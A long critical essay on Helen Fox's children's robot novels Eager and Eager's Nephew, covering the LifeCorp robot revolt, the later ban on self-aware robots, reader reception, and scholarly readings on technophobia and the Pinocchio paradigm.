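# Helen Fox's Eager's Nephew: feeling robots, the revolt at LifeCorp and the ban on self-aware machines

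## The first novel: a robot with feelings and the revolt at LifeCorp

*Eager's Nephew* is a children's science-fiction novel by the English writer Helen Fox. It is the second of three books about Eager, a household robot who has feelings and learns from experience as a child does. Fox studied history and modern languages at Oxford and worked as a primary school teacher, marketing executive, tour guide and actress before she became a writer.

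*Fox, Helen 1962–*, an entry on Encyclopedia.com, lists the trilogy. Hodder Children's Books published *Eager* in Britain in 2003, and Wendy Lamb Books published it in the United States in 2004. *Eager's Nephew* came out in Britain in 2004, in September according to FictionDB's page on the book, and *Eager and the Mermaid* followed in 2007. The American edition of *Eager's Nephew* came out in August 2006. The robot revolt happens in *Eager*. *Eager's Nephew* begins about twenty years later, when the law forbids anyone to build a robot like Eager.

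Critics have written little about *Eager* beyond short reviews, which seldom give away endings. The fullest accounts of how the revolt ends come from readers who posted spoilers online, and these readers sometimes disagree.

### Life under LifeCorp

*Eager* takes place in Britain at the end of the 21st century, after the petrol has run out. An adult tells Fleur Bell, the teenage daughter of the central family, about the polluted rivers, dying trees, floods and droughts of the past, and about the thousands of young people who demanded healthy food, clean air and a fairer system. A reader named Terri quotes this passage in a long Goodreads review, which gives page numbers and is the best available source for the novel's later chapters. The young people got clean air, but it is less clear that they got a fairer system.

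According to the publisher's synopsis at Blackwell's, natural resources are now rationed to the technocrats, the privileged class, and a global company called LifeCorp makes all the major decisions. LifeCorp also supplies transport, food, water, houses and places of learning. Below the technocrats are professionals such as the Bells, and below them are the poor of the cities. Kirkus Reviews (2004) noted that nobody starves or lacks a home, but robots do the manual work and have left the city people unemployable. According to a reader's summary on LibraryCat, there are also curfews because marauders attack the rich. An underground movement opposes LifeCorp, and one character says people still have to fight for the freedom to speak, travel, choose their own jobs and build things for themselves.

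Fox introduces the travel restriction as a joke in chapter 1. Mr Bell, an architect, has helped to win a competition to design a LifeCorp factory, but is a little disappointed that the site is on the edge of the city, because he would have been allowed to travel if it had been in Italy or Tanzania, as he had hoped. Some reviewers call him a LifeCorp employee, but in chapter 1 he works with other architects and LifeCorp is the client. Freedom in *Eager* is therefore a problem for humans before it is one for robots, and LifeCorp, which sells the robots, is a large part of that problem.

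### A robot who has to grow up

The Bells' butler, Grumps, is an old model whose timer is failing, and nobody can repair him. The family cannot afford LifeCorp's newest robot, the BDC4. Instead, a friend, Professor Ogden, lends them an experimental robot, the EGR3, to help Grumps. They call him Eager.

Ogden used to work for LifeCorp. According to the Encyclopedia.com entry, the company had pulled the EGR3 from production because it was capable of independent thought. Ogden built Eager in secret, according to the LibraryCat summary. Ordinary robots in this world carry out the tasks in their programs, but Eager is self-aware. He can think for himself and feel emotion, and he learns by trial and error.

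Terri quotes a speech explaining why Eager is sent to a family. The speaker says that simulations can teach a robot about the physical world, but that Eager needs people around him to learn about life, including such things as love, loyalty, courage, envy and loss. He also needs room to make mistakes, as when he learns not to clean a sticky baby in a washing machine. No programmer would have thought to write that rule down, which is roughly Ogden's case for a robot that learns. Another robot later argues more generally that nobody can program a robot to know everything, so robots must learn and will make mistakes as they do, and that the same is probably true of humans.

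Fox compares Eager with Charlotte, the baby and the youngest Bell. Both are beginners in the same house, but Eager learns faster. Books for Keeps, a British magazine about children's books, singled out his impatience with her slow progress.

The American publisher, Penguin Random House, says Eager feels wonder, excitement and loss. The British synopsis adds confusion, and awe at the glamorous BDC4s. One Goodreads reader thinks he picks up emotions by watching people, the way he picks up chores. The publishers mention both his learning and his feelings, but no published account explains how one produces the other. Eager can also lie, which the LibraryCat reader mentions with some surprise. This fits his design, since a robot that works out for itself what to do can also work out what not to say.

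### The house that sulks

The house is the first machine in the book to show signs of a temper, before Eager does. This happens in chapter 1, which the shopping site Desertcart reprints.

The Bells' house talks. It wakes the family, sets the shower temperature and searches for news they might like on the gobetween, the network that has replaced the internet. Gavin, Fleur's younger brother, is sure he asked it to wake him with his favourite music, but he got a shrill "Wakey! Wakey!" in his ear. Downstairs, in a bad mood, he reminds the house that his mother dislikes machines in the dining room.

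"I am not a machine," the house replies.

Gavin tells it that it certainly is one, only without a body, and orders it to turn itself off. The green light by the door takes a long time to start flickering and even longer to go out. Gavin knows that machines are not supposed to have personalities, apart from the ones their owners choose, but if asked, he would call this one "stubborn and sulky".

The joke works because a sulking house and a slow switch look the same from the breakfast table. Gavin has only the pause to judge by, and a house that plays the wrong alarm may just have a fault. But Fox has already shown her readers more than Gavin sees. Before dawn, the narrator follows the house as it checks on the sleeping family room by room and zooms in on Fleur's duvet to "reassure itself" that she is breathing. A child who has read that page will find it hard to believe that the house feels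 nothing.

Grumps rolls in at breakfast, wishes everyone good evening and serves tomato soup. When Fleur starts to protest, Mrs Bell hushes her to spare his feelings and thanks him. After a silence, she wonders aloud about a ladle, and perhaps some cereal. Yet her own rule is that machines are not allowed in the dining room. In principle she regards Grumps as equipment, but she treats him as a person when he is standing there patiently with the tureen lid in his hand. Fox leaves readers to notice the inconsistency.

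Chapter 1 does not settle whether Grumps has feelings. He apologises for forgetting, but a butler's program would include apologies. Later chapters suggest more strongly that he does have them. A Kidsreads review, which a Goodreads reader reprints, describes a scene in which Grumps tells what it is like to learn from the house that his family wants to replace him, and this makes the earlier incident with the soup a little less funny.

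### Socrates on the gobetween

Eager concludes from Grumps's situation that people get rid of robots they no longer need, a conclusion the Bells have avoided. The Kidsreads reviewer says that Eager becomes obsessed with death, and he raises the subject with an expert.

The gobetween carries calls and news, and it also runs lifelike simulations, including some of dead philosophers. Gavin and Eager use it to talk with Socrates, the Athenian who taught by asking questions and whom his city put to death in 399 BC. Their subjects, according to Books for Keeps, are death, rights and freedom. (Terri calls the philosopher Sophocles, a slip worth remembering when her review is the only source for something.)

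The lines she quotes give an idea of the method, though she does not name the speakers. How can anyone know about death before dying? And how can there be a good death without a good life? The second question is more useful to Eager, because nobody can tell him what happens to a robot after the scrapheap, but he can do something about how he lives until then. Another passage, eleven pages later, says that someone who was ignorant of the facts and now knows better has taken a step toward the good life. This is encouraging for a robot who learns by blundering, since it means that even the washing machine episode counts as progress.

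Socrates is a slightly odd teacher here because he is a simulation, and Eager was sent to the Bells on the grounds that simulations cannot teach what matters. Perhaps the two kinds of lesson are different. Socrates can help Eager think about loss, but Eager has to lose someone to know what it is. Grumps is destroyed partway through the book, and Eager grieves for him.

There is less evidence about rights. Terri finds the right to be free, the right to be happy and free will as early as page 21. Free will comes up again near the end, in the question of whether people really choose what they do or something greater controls them. That problem is sharper for a robot than for Gavin, because somebody did write the robot's program. But Eager doesn't claim a right for himself in any of the lines that reviewers quote.

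Eager asks whether he is alive. The Bells argue about this before they meet him. In an exchange that Terri quotes, one of them says that animals are alive, whereas a robot is only a machine with a power source. Another replies that animals also need power, which they get by eating. On page 201, Eager is told that he is "sort of alive" because he can see, think, talk and move, but not alive as trees are, because organisms can reproduce and he is a machine. This is a fair biological answer, but it doesn't address what worried him. The argument about reproduction also no longer holds by the second book, when self-aware robots can reproduce.

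### The revolt, step by step

The BDC4 is LifeCorp's luxury model, sold under the slogan "Robot by name, friend by nature" and so humanlike that some people find it creepy. Only technocrats and government officials can afford one. The Morrises, a technocrat family, buy one called Boadicea for their daughter Marcia, who is Fleur's best friend. The name is based on the letters BDC, much as "Eager" is based on EGR. It also foreshadows the revolt, since Boadicea was the British queen who led an uprising against the Romans.

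The first harm is social. Marcia soon prefers her robot to Fleur, which proves the slogan accurate. In a line on LibraryThing's *Eager* page that is evidently hers, Fleur insists that she is not unhappy about this, only cross.

Then the BDC4s begin to disappear for long periods and hold secret meetings. Gavin and Fleur investigate with Eager's help. Around this time, Grumps meets his end in circumstances the British publisher calls strange. A Goodreads reader named Janice explains that someone, or something, was trying to get hold of Eager.

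The BDC4s then openly rebel against their owners. According to the LibraryCat summary, they take the head of LifeCorp hostage, and Eager has to save the captive. It is unclear whether they take anyone else, since a LibraryThing reader reports that they kidnap "people" while Janice mentions one person.

The rescue is the least certain part. According to one Goodreads reader, Eager works out how to pick up the BDC4s' signals and uses them to draw the robots to the edge of a cliff, where they fall to their deaths. This fits a remark on LibraryThing that the advanced robots run on radio waves and the simpler ones on batteries. Another Goodreads reader complains of having to reread "Eager's cliff dive" but doesn't explain the signals.

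After the revolt, Professor Ogden takes charge of LifeCorp, according to a reader on LibraryThing, and Mr Bell wonders whether all robots should now be like Eager. LifeCorp had earlier dropped Eager's model because it thought for itself, and had instead backed a friendlier-looking product, which took the company's chief executive hostage.

### Was it a revolt for robot rights?

Reviewers fairly call the events in *Eager* a revolt, but calling them a "robot-rights revolt" goes well beyond the evidence. In a revolt for rights, the rebels demand something for themselves, and no synopsis or review of the book records a demand by the BDC4s. They may make one in a chapter that nobody has quoted. If they do, it made little impression on the people who wrote about the book, several of whom were looking hard for its themes.

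Readers do report a cause for the revolt. Janice writes that the BDC4s have the personalities of dead people and lack the prime directive, the built-in command to serve humans and do no harm. Another Goodreads reader, Rebecca, attributes their humanlike manner to transplanted memories. Late in the book, a character remarks that memories shape who we are and that most adults yearn for some part of their "lost world". One guess from these details is that the BDC4s want back the lives their memories came from, which would be a sad motive. Terri quotes a verdict from the closing pages that blames the makers, calling the affair a sorry tale of ambition and hubris.

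Janice says that Eager lacks the directive too, so its absence cannot be the whole explanation. If she is right, Eager, who saves the hostage, is as free to do harm as the robots who took him. The difference is in how they got their characters. Eager developed his by living with the Bells and making mistakes in front of them, while the BDC4s received theirs ready-made from dead people. The plot's main argument therefore seems to be about upbringing much more than rights.

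It also makes the cliff scene uncomfortable. One of the novel's rules for robots, which Terri quotes, forbids a robot to harm another robot unless that robot is endangering a human being. Eager's act falls within the exception. But a LibraryThing reader says that LifeCorp designed the BDC4s with emotions as well as memories. If so, Eager, who spends much of the book afraid of death, sends a group of feeling machines to their deaths. No reviewer mentions anyone mourning them, though someone mourns Grumps, who could not tell breakfast from dinner.

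## Eager's Nephew: self-aware robots under a ban

When *Eager's Nephew* begins, about twenty years after the revolt, Eager is an illegal kind of robot. According to Penguin Random House, scientists may no longer build robots that can think for themselves and feel emotion, and Eager and others like him have spent years in hiding. Once a year he secretly visits the Bells. A reader on LibraryThing adds that the visit lasts a week and that Professor Ogden helped him hide.

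This is a hard arrangement for a robot who learns by living with people, since he now gets one week of them a year.

### The stowaway

This year Eager has a passenger he doesn't know about, Ogden's newest invention, Jonquil. He seems to be Eager's "nephew" only because the same man made them both. The British synopsis on Goodreads describes a "tinselly structure" that can change shape without limit. Jonquil is very intelligent, curious and impatient, and he always wants to be in the middle of things.

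Eager is shocked to find Jonquil. According to Kirkus Reviews, he insists that Jonquil hide from the Bells for their protection. Jonquil finds this difficult, partly because the human world is new to him and he can't always tell fact from fiction, according to the full American blurb on the library e-book service OverDrive. He gets into danger and causes havoc for everyone else.

It is a little odd that Jonquil has to hide from the Bells when Eager doesn't. No reviewer explains this, but the dates suggest a reason. Ogden built Eager before the ban and Jonquil after it, so Jonquil's existence proves that Ogden has broken the law. If the Bells knew about Jonquil, they would have a second, more serious secret to keep.

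### The father who is not himself

Fleur Bell now has a daughter, Ju, and her old friend Marcia, who once preferred a BDC4 to Fleur's company, has a son, Finbar. Fleur's husband works on a space station and talks to the family regularly on the gobetween, but lately he has not seemed himself.

Eager and Jonquil try to find out why, with the help of Ju and Finbar. The Kirkus reviewer says the Bells have stumbled into international intrigues, identity theft and disturbing virtual realities. A trade listing on Bookwire places the mysteries at a "Space Factory".

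The published accounts don't connect these details. The obvious guess is that somebody has stolen the husband's identity and that a simulation is making his calls. The gobetween could already do this in the first novel, where it produced a Socrates good enough to argue with. If the guess is right, the humans share Jonquil's inability to tell fact from fiction. Fleur has known her husband for years, but she has only a feeling that something about him is off.

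At the end, according to the Goodreads reviewer Conan Tigard, Eager has to pretend to be an alien to save Ju's father from the ISA. Tigard doesn't spell out the initials, though a space agency seems likely, and he doesn't explain why an alien would succeed where a robot would fail. The ban may be the reason, since a self-aware robot who approached the authorities would be giving himself up, and no one mentions a law against aliens. Or perhaps Fox simply wanted a funny ending. Either way, Eager keeps the same thoughts and feelings in disguise and lies only about where he came from.

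None of the published synopses or reviews mentions a robot revolt or a plot by LifeCorp in this book. There is no evidence that the Space Factory is the LifeCorp factory that Fleur's father helped to design, or that LifeCorp owns both, though the Space Factory may remind readers of the earlier one.

### Three robots and what they feel

Eager is now the cautious one, with good reason, and he has twenty years of experience. Yet in the British synopsis he finds the human world more bewildering than ever, and the LibraryThing reader says that he and Jonquil learn about new emotions. This fits the first novel, which suggests that his feelings develop through living with people. If so, a robot who has spent most of his time in hiding will still have feelings to discover.

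Jonquil complicates that account. He has hardly met any people, yet he is already impatient, curious and excitable, so at least part of his temperament must have come with him from Ogden's workshop. Human babies are similar, since some are placid and some are furious before they have learned much. Jonquil lacks judgement, but he can be wrong about what is happening and still feel something about it, just as a child can feel real fear of a monster in a film. He also improves. A Goodreads reader named Laurence says that Jonquil starts as a nuisance and ends up saving lives.

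His body is the more unusual feature. The BDC4s looked so human that owners took them for friends, whereas Jonquil has no fixed shape and, as Tigard notes, can break into separate parts. Readers therefore have to judge his feelings by what he does rather than by his face. Fox had tried something like this on a small scale with the Bells' house, which sulked despite having no body. Tigard thought that children might have trouble understanding Jonquil, and his separate parts do raise a puzzle. If half of him is in the kitchen and half is in the garden, it is unclear which half is impatient. Nobody reports whether Fox addresses this.

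The third robot, who accompanies Eager and Jonquil, is an actress who speaks only Elizabethan English. The Kirkus reviewer found her amusing. Some of the comedy probably depends on the readers' age. OverDrive gives the book a reading level of 4.5, about the middle of the American fourth grade, so many of them will find Elizabethan English as unfamiliar as Jonquil does.

She is also a difficult case because an actress shows feelings on demand, so her speeches are poor evidence of what she feels. The same is true of human actresses, as Fox, who used to be one, would have known. No published account makes clear whether this robot is self-aware. If she isn't, she may be a legal machine that speaks like a tragic heroine, travelling with an illegal one who looks like a Christmas decoration but has plenty of feelings. If she is, she has to express her feelings in the language of another century,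 and people may laugh at her when she is serious.

### What the ban forbids, and why

The ban on developing self-aware robots applies worldwide, according to Bookwire. Nothing suggests that it covers the ordinary robots that do the manual work in Fox's world.

Accounts of the ban's length differ. The Kirkus reviewer writes that self-aware robots have "long been outlawed" but gives no number, while the LibraryThing reader says the ban has been in place for ten years. Most sources put twenty years between the two novels, although one Goodreads reader says fifteen. These figures can all be roughly right, since the ban need not have lasted for the whole gap between the novels. But if the ban is only ten years old, it began long after the revolt, and Eager could have lived openly for some years before he had to disappear.

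The only official-looking reason in print for governments' ban on self-aware robots is on Bookwire, which says it exists "for fear they will compete with humans". Robots could compete with humans without attacking anyone, so the ban need not be a response to the BDC4s. Only one reader connects the two. Natalie writes on Goodreads that robots like Eager are not allowed because they can do damage, as the first book showed. Her inference is sensible, but she also says she hadn't finished the sequel.

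Nobody explains what the robots would compete for, but jobs are the most likely answer. In the first novel, ordinary robots had already put the city's poor out of work, and there is no sign that any government banned those robots. A self-aware robot could do the work of an architect or a technocrat. If lawmakers feared this, they acted only when the machines threatened people like themselves. This reading goes beyond the published accounts, but it fits the unequal society Fox describes.

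It is unclear how Ogden could still build Jonquil under the ban. A Goodreads reader enjoyed learning how certain scientists "got around" it but didn't explain how. The phrase could mean that they found a loophole, but secrecy seems more likely, since a legal Jonquil would have less need to hide and Ogden had built Eager in secret too. According to a reader of the first novel, Ogden also took charge of LifeCorp after the revolt. If he still held that post when he built Jonquil, the head of the company that makes the world's robots was breaking the ban, but no source confirms that he still held it.

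### Is the ban a good law?

If the lawmakers had the BDC4s in mind, they had a strong case. Marcia thought Boadicea was her best friend, and neither she nor her parents saw the revolt coming. An inspector would have done no better by interviewing the robots, because a self-aware robot can lie, and even Eager can. Checking for the built-in command to do no harm would not have worked either, if the reader who says that Eager also lacks it is right. A law that allowed the good robots and banned the bad ones would need a test to tell them apart, and nobody in these books seems to have one. Mistakes would also be serious, because LifeCorp sold many copies of the same model, and the copies rebelled together.

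Fear of competition adds to this case, because a company can manufacture workers much faster than people can raise children. The problem gets worse if self-aware robots can reproduce without a company's help.

The ban even has some benefit for robots. Eager spent much of the first novel afraid of the scrapheap. A law against making more beings who can feel that fear is not obviously cruel, because robots that are never built don't miss out on anything.

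The main objection to the ban is that it targets the wrong feature, self-awareness. Eager and the BDC4s were all self-aware but had different upbringings, and the BDC4s took a hostage whom Eager saved. A better law might have forbidden companies to give robots the memories of dead people and required each new robot to grow up slowly in a household where somebody could watch how it turned out.

The ban makes that kind of upbringing nearly impossible. Ogden continues his work out of sight, so Jonquil misses the apprenticeship that Eager had. Jonquil enters the human world as a stowaway and has to hide from the one family with experience of teaching a robot like him. Some of the havoc he causes is surely his own fault, but some is what you would expect from a powerful and excitable young mind that nobody has been allowed to bring up properly.

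A defender of the ban could fairly reply that one professor with one robot is a much smaller danger than a corporation with a sales department. No account of the second novel mentions anything like the BDC4s on sale, so the ban may well have achieved its main purpose. It looks reasonable as a limit on what LifeCorp can sell, but it is much harder to defend as a rule against ever raising another robot like Eager, because the only robot known to have had that upbringing turned out well.

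### The robots who already exist

All of these arguments concern robots that nobody has built yet. They don't show what anyone should do with Eager.

Published descriptions of the book differ on what the law bans. In Penguin Random House's description, it bans scientists from building self-aware robots. But the bookseller Booktopia has Eager in hiding because of a ban on "his type of robot", and LibraryThing's catalogue summary refers to a world that has banned self-aware robots altogether. Eager has done nothing wrong if the law only bans building such robots, but if it bans the robots themselves, he is illegal just by being switched on. The plot seems to need a ban on the robots themselves, or at least officials who act as if there were one, because otherwise Eager could spend the whole year with the Bells. None of the summaries describes what would happen to him if he were caught.

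The case for caution is also weaker with Eager than with a new robot. Lawmakers have to guess how a new robot will behave, and the BDC4s give them reason to expect harm. Eager has a record of more than twenty years, which includes rescuing the head of LifeCorp, and no reviewer mentions his hurting a human being. His record with the BDC4s, which ended up at the bottom of a cliff, is less clean. If officials were still worried, they could register him, supervise him or question him at a hearing. A hearing would be awkward for them, though, because it would treat Eager as someone with his own side of the story, while the law treats him as a prohibited object.

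Jonquil's position is worse because his existence is against the rule. But Ogden broke it, and Jonquil had no say. People don't usually hold children responsible for the circumstances of their birth, and it is hard to see why a robot who can think and feel should be held responsible for his creation.

Eager doesn't make this argument himself in any account of the book. He discussed rights with Socrates when he was new, but reviewers of the sequel don't describe him asking for a repeal or even complaining. He and Jonquil risk their safety to help their human friends, and readers have to notice for themselves that the law gives the robots nothing in return.

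### After the ban

In the third novel, *Eager and the Mermaid*, the ban on building self-aware robots is over and Eager can come out of hiding, but his freedom doesn't last. According to the synopsis on QBD's *Eager And The Mermaid* page, the authorities begin to round up self-aware robots because humans lack the expertise to solve a growing technological crisis on Earth and need the robots' help. The ban may have contributed to that shortage of expertise by driving the cleverest robots into hiding and stopping most people from making more, although the link isn't in the synopsis.

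The end of the ban evidently gave robots permission to exist and very little else. The authorities treat Eager as a danger in the second novel and as a resource in the third, and he can't refuse in either case. Governments conscript humans in emergencies too, and this crisis does sound like one, but a conscript is normally a citizen with a term of service and some protection under the law. The crisis will affect robots as well as humans, so the robots had their own reason to help, but the synopsis doesn't mention anyone asking them before the round-up.

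The philosopher Mary Midgley discussed a real case with some of the same features in her essay *Is a Dolphin a Person?* Two dolphins in a research laboratory in Hawaii lived without other dolphins, human company in the tank or the toys they used to play with. One of them, Puka, stopped cooperating reliably in the experiments, began to harm herself and finally became lethargic. A man named Le Vasseur feared that she would die and knew of no law he could use to help the dolphins, so he released them. His defence in court depended on whether a dolphin could be "another", someone for whose sake a person may break the law, and the court decided against him.

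Eager's friends would face the same difficulty if they tried to free him, at least if he is still legally equipment. Puka's refusal is also a warning to the authorities in the novel, who want expert advice from their captives and can't easily get it from one who has given up.

While the authorities are holding Eager captive, he makes robot friends, which has been his greatest dream. He had apparently made none during his years in hiding, although other robots were in hiding too. One of the new friends is Dulcie, the mermaid of the title, a fellow captive who is half dolphin and half animat (an artificial animal). The synopsis hints that the friends may not be all they appear to be.

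## How reviewers, readers and scholars have judged the books

*Eager's Nephew* had a small and mixed reception. Kirkus Reviews (2006) found its mysteries compelling and the adventure "cute", but complained that they resolve "far too quickly" and lead to a "sadly flat conclusion". No other trade review is easy to find. *School Library Journal* and *Booklist*, the American magazines that many librarians consult before buying, don't seem to have a review of it online. Either may have printed one in 2006, and British papers may have covered the Hodder edition in 2004.

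By March 2026, Goodreads readers had given *Eager's Nephew* 148 ratings, with an average of about 3.6 out of 5. *Eager* has nearly eight times as many ratings there, with an average of about 3.7.

| Stars | *Eager's Nephew* | *Eager* |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 36 (24%) | 287 (25%) |
| 4 | 47 (32%) | 422 (37%) |
| 3 | 46 (31%) | 315 (28%) |
| 2 | 12 (8%) | 81 (7%) |
| 1 | 7 (5%) | 34 (3%) |

The averages differ by about a tenth of a star. With only 148 ratings on one side, chance alone would often produce a gap that size, even if the raters were random samples of each book's readers. They aren't, because people choose whether to rate a book. Most people who pick up a sequel liked the first book, which should raise the sequel's score. Many of the children who read the sequel when it was new probably never rated it. The ratings show little more than that some people liked the book and others didn't.

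The written reviews on Goodreads are more useful because they give reasons. Conan Tigard, who gave the book 5 out of 10, kept waiting for excitement that never came. Cheryl found "contrivances and implausibilities galore" and would have been annoyed by them at ten or eleven. Guinevere tried it with an eight-year-old son, and neither of them enjoyed it. Laurence, however, called it wonderful and thought its future realistic. Natalie, who had not yet finished it, called it the "Best book ever". Megan Mitchell thought it really good but wished that Fox had explained some minor details.

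Tigard and the Kirkus reviewer disagree about most of the book. One found no real plot, while the other found compelling mysteries, but the ending disappointed both. Their disappointment and the details Mitchell found unexplained suggest that Fox left some of what she set up unresolved.

### Why the first novel did better

Four of the Goodreads reviewers of the sequel say or imply that they preferred *Eager*. Reviews of *Eager* give some idea why.

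Kirkus Reviews called the book "*The Jetsons* in a lightweight dystopia", referring to the American cartoon about a space-age family with a robot maid. The reviewer didn't find the adventure thrilling, but found Eager's discoveries about life, made in amusing conversations with Socrates, thought-provoking. Books for Keeps called the story original and well paced and Eager "most engaging", but found the characterisation in general "a little thin".

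Readers on Goodreads disagreed in similar ways. Charlotte Neal liked Eager's struggle with the meaning of life but thought the BDC4 plot unnecessary, and would have made the death of Grumps the climax. Michaela June enjoyed the "taste of philosophy" and thought the first third was the best part. Sully Duffey found it monotonous, partly because Eager takes so long to appear. Amanda Northrup read three-quarters of the book in one sitting. Kathie Yang reread a childhood favourite in 2024, gave it five stars and joked that Kazuo Ishiguro "wants what helen fox has", probably referring to *Klara and the Sun*, his 2021 novel about an artificial friend.

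*Eager* is often praised for its hero and its questions, and often criticized for its plot. The sequel seems to rely on its plot. Its reviewers mention identity theft and virtual realities, but nothing like the conversations with Socrates. That would explain some of the disappointment, though the sequel may contain such conversations that reviewers didn't mention.

The West Sussex Children's Book Award shortlisted *Eager* for 2005–2006, and a Pennsylvania library catalogue lists it as a selection of the Junior Library Guild, a service that chooses new books for American libraries. No similar honours are on record for the sequel.

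A young reader who reviewed *Eager* for the *Guardian*'s website in 2011 found it very funny and "at one point a lesson in paranoia against technology". The reviewer seems to have meant this as a compliment, but it would have worried one scholar of children's literature.

### A bias against technology?

Noga Applebaum, in *Representations of Technology in Science Fiction for Young People* (2010), argues that science fiction for the young is biased against technology, although the genre is famous for celebrating it. She attributes this bias to an old idea, which adults like to believe, that children are innocent and close to nature, so machines look like a threat to them. Children are also often better with computers than their parents are, which undermines the authority that adults get from knowing more. Novelists respond by depicting futures that technology has ruined. Applebaum objects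 that these books teach children to fear tools they already enjoy and will later depend on.

Applebaum's evidence is a collection of about 200 novels published between 1980 and 2008. In a 2010 review for the International Research Society for Children's Literature (IRSCL), Lydia Kokkola reports that Applebaum analyses about a quarter of them. The great majority are at best ambivalent about technology. Very few present it as neutral, with its value depending on how people use it. Kokkola found the argument convincing, but she doubted that children who understand technology better than adults would accept the warnings uncritically.

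Neither Kokkola nor the publisher's summary mentions Helen Fox. All three Eager novels came out in the period Applebaum covers, so they could be in the collection. But Kokkola was surprised to find no Diana Wynne Jones in it, and Fox, who is much less well known, may be missing too.

*Eager* could fairly be added to the list of offenders. A company sells friendly robots that turn on their owners, and other robots have already taken the city people's jobs. Terri, on Goodreads, thinks the novel's basic warning about the dangers of technology will be clear to children. Whitleigh Haney evidently understood it and had exactly the reaction that worries Applebaum, writing on the same page that if everything gets that advanced, "I hope I'm not around to see it!"

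The hero of *Eager* is a machine, as are Grumps and the house. The children enjoy their technology, using simulations to travel and to argue with a dead philosopher, and Northrup finished the book thinking that "some cool things" were coming. The plot doesn't teach children to defer to adults, since Gavin and Fleur notice what is wrong with the BDC4s while the adults go on buying them. The book even shows LifeCorp some sympathy. A reader on LibraryThing was pleased that the people behind the "evil mega-corporation" turned out to be merely "self-centered and short-sighted".

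Terri quotes two lines that suggest Fox knew the tradition she was working in. On page 253, a character calls the robot that turns against its creator "the old story" and adds, "We love to scare ourselves." A few pages earlier, a character discusses Icarus, the boy in Greek myth who flew too near the sun. The character says that reaching for things beyond us is part of being human and that the secret is to know when to stop, whereas the usual moral is that Icarus should have stayed low.

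The sequel is harder to fit into Applebaum's account. Its disturbing virtual realities support her account, but the fear of technology has now become law, and the story follows the robots that the law forbids. *Eager's Nephew* can therefore be read as a story about what technophobia does to someone who doesn't deserve it.

Victoria Flanagan, in a 2014 book on young adult fiction, agrees that an anti-technology pattern had been dominant in writing for the young since the 1980s, but thinks it has begun to change. According to Katherine Ford's 2016 review for the British Society for Literature and Science, Flanagan finds more books since 2000 that show technology helping young people, though they also show its drawbacks. Lykke Guanio-Uluru, writing in 2017 for HVL, a Norwegian university, adds that interest in such themes is less evident in books for younger readers. Neither reviewer mentions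 Fox, but *Eager*, published in 2003 for children of about 9 to 12, looks like an early example of this change, in the age group where Flanagan found fewer such books.

### Robots who explain people

*Review Rewind* (Bird, 2024) reprints a 2016 review of Peter Brown's *The Wild Robot* by Betsy Bird, an American librarian who reviews children's books on a *School Library Journal* blog. Bird complains that fictional robots tend to exist only to explain what it is to be human. She names this trap after Data, the android officer in *Star Trek*, and calls the result "philosophy lite". She liked Brown's robot, Roz, whom she calls "a kind of anti-Pinocchio", because Roz is stranded on an island and worries first about surviving and then about making connections.

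Bird doesn't mention Fox either. She says she has read children's books in which robots don't understand why they lack the rights of the humans around them, but she gives no titles, and nothing connects the remark with Eager.

The British blurb for the first novel, on QBD, is an example of Bird's trap. It says that Eager "tries to learn what it means to be human" and has him ask, "Am I human? Am I a machine?" The American blurb from Penguin Random House has him ask what it means to be alive. In that version he may be asking about himself rather than studying humans, and the answer will affect how he feels about the scrapheap.

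Publishers write blurbs to sell books, so neither version proves much about the novel. The details that readers quote and recall from it give some support to each. One speaker calls humans "a stupid lot" for making a fuss about a machine and supposes that the fuss must come from something about the way they are made. In that line, a robot prompts humans to think about themselves. But Eager also has troubles of his own. A reader on Goodreads recalls that Eager begins to feel the Bells are using him, and that he stays after they tell him they aren't. A robot with no interest in human nature could have the same worry.

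Reviewers disagree about whether the philosophy is "lite". Michaela June called it rudimentary, but Terri thought there might be too much of it for the age group. The question of how anyone can know about death before dying may not seem simple to a nine-year-old who has never considered it.

### The Pinocchio paradigm

Hamilton and Piper (2025), in *The Evolution of AI Characters in Children's Literature*, make a broader version of Bird's point. They use "Pinocchio paradigm" for stories in which an artificial being strives to become human or to win human approval. In Carlo Collodi's 1883 novel, the puppet is punished when he tries to live on his own terms, and he earns happiness only when he becomes a real boy. Hamilton and Piper think children's books are slowly leaving this pattern behind, but that human approval is still the usual measure of an artificial character's worth.

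They test the idea on three novels: Mary Pearson's *The Adoration of Jenna Fox*, Brown's *The Wild Robot* and Kirsty Applebaum's *TrooFriend*. They don't discuss Helen Fox, and the shared surname is a coincidence. By their strict standard, Roz, Bird's anti-Pinocchio, only partly escapes, because she lives among animals who behave like people and finds her purpose in helping them. They also object to the climax of *The Wild Robot*, in which other robots arrive as aggressors and meet a quick, brutal end. Roz remains the one good robot because none of the others gets her chance to develop.

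This objection fits *Eager* well. The BDC4s rebel and, by one reader's account, go over a cliff, while Eager goes home to the Bells. He also seems to want human approval, since the Bells' reassurance is enough to make him stay. But no account of the trilogy says that he wants to become human, and according to the third novel's synopsis, his greatest dream is to have robot friends. Jonquil seems even less like Pinocchio, since he can take any shape he likes and no reviewer suggests that he would prefer to be a boy.

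Hamilton and Piper also propose a test for such books, based on the Bechdel test, which a film passes if at least two women in it talk to each other about something other than a man. A book passes their version if two AI characters talk to each other about something other than humanity. They think few children's books would pass. In *TrooFriend*, for example, the android Ivy doesn't meet another android until the final pages.

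*Eager's Nephew* has an advantage on this test because its two main robots travel together and a robot actress joins them. Reviewers describe only one exchange between Eager and Jonquil, in Kirkus Reviews, where Eager insists that Jonquil hide from the Bells. Whether this passes depends on what "about humanity" means. It fails if any talk about humans counts, but two fugitives discussing where to hide should pass if the phrase means human nature or how to be more like a person. The mystery of Fleur's husband raises the same problem, because it gives the robots plenty to talk about but all of it concerns a man. The book probably passes, since it needs only one suitable conversation in about 300 pages, but no reviewer quotes the dialogue that would settle it.

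The first novel may pass too. When the house tells Grumps that the Bells want to replace him, two machines are discussing a machine's future, although humans are making the decision. The speech about how robots, and probably humans, have to learn from mistakes may also count if another robot is listening, since it is mainly about robots. The rebel BDC4s have a society of their own, but if they spend their secret meetings plotting against their owners, those meetings fail on a strict reading.

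Passing the test wouldn't prove that a book imagines its robots well, just as a film isn't good because two women in it discuss the weather. Hamilton and Piper admit that any test humans devise will carry some human assumptions. More broadly, they want stories about communities of artificial beings with their own relationships and ways of making meaning. Fox had the material for such a story, since Eager and other self-aware robots spent years in hiding, together or apart, but *Eager's Nephew* begins when Eager leaves to visit the Bells.
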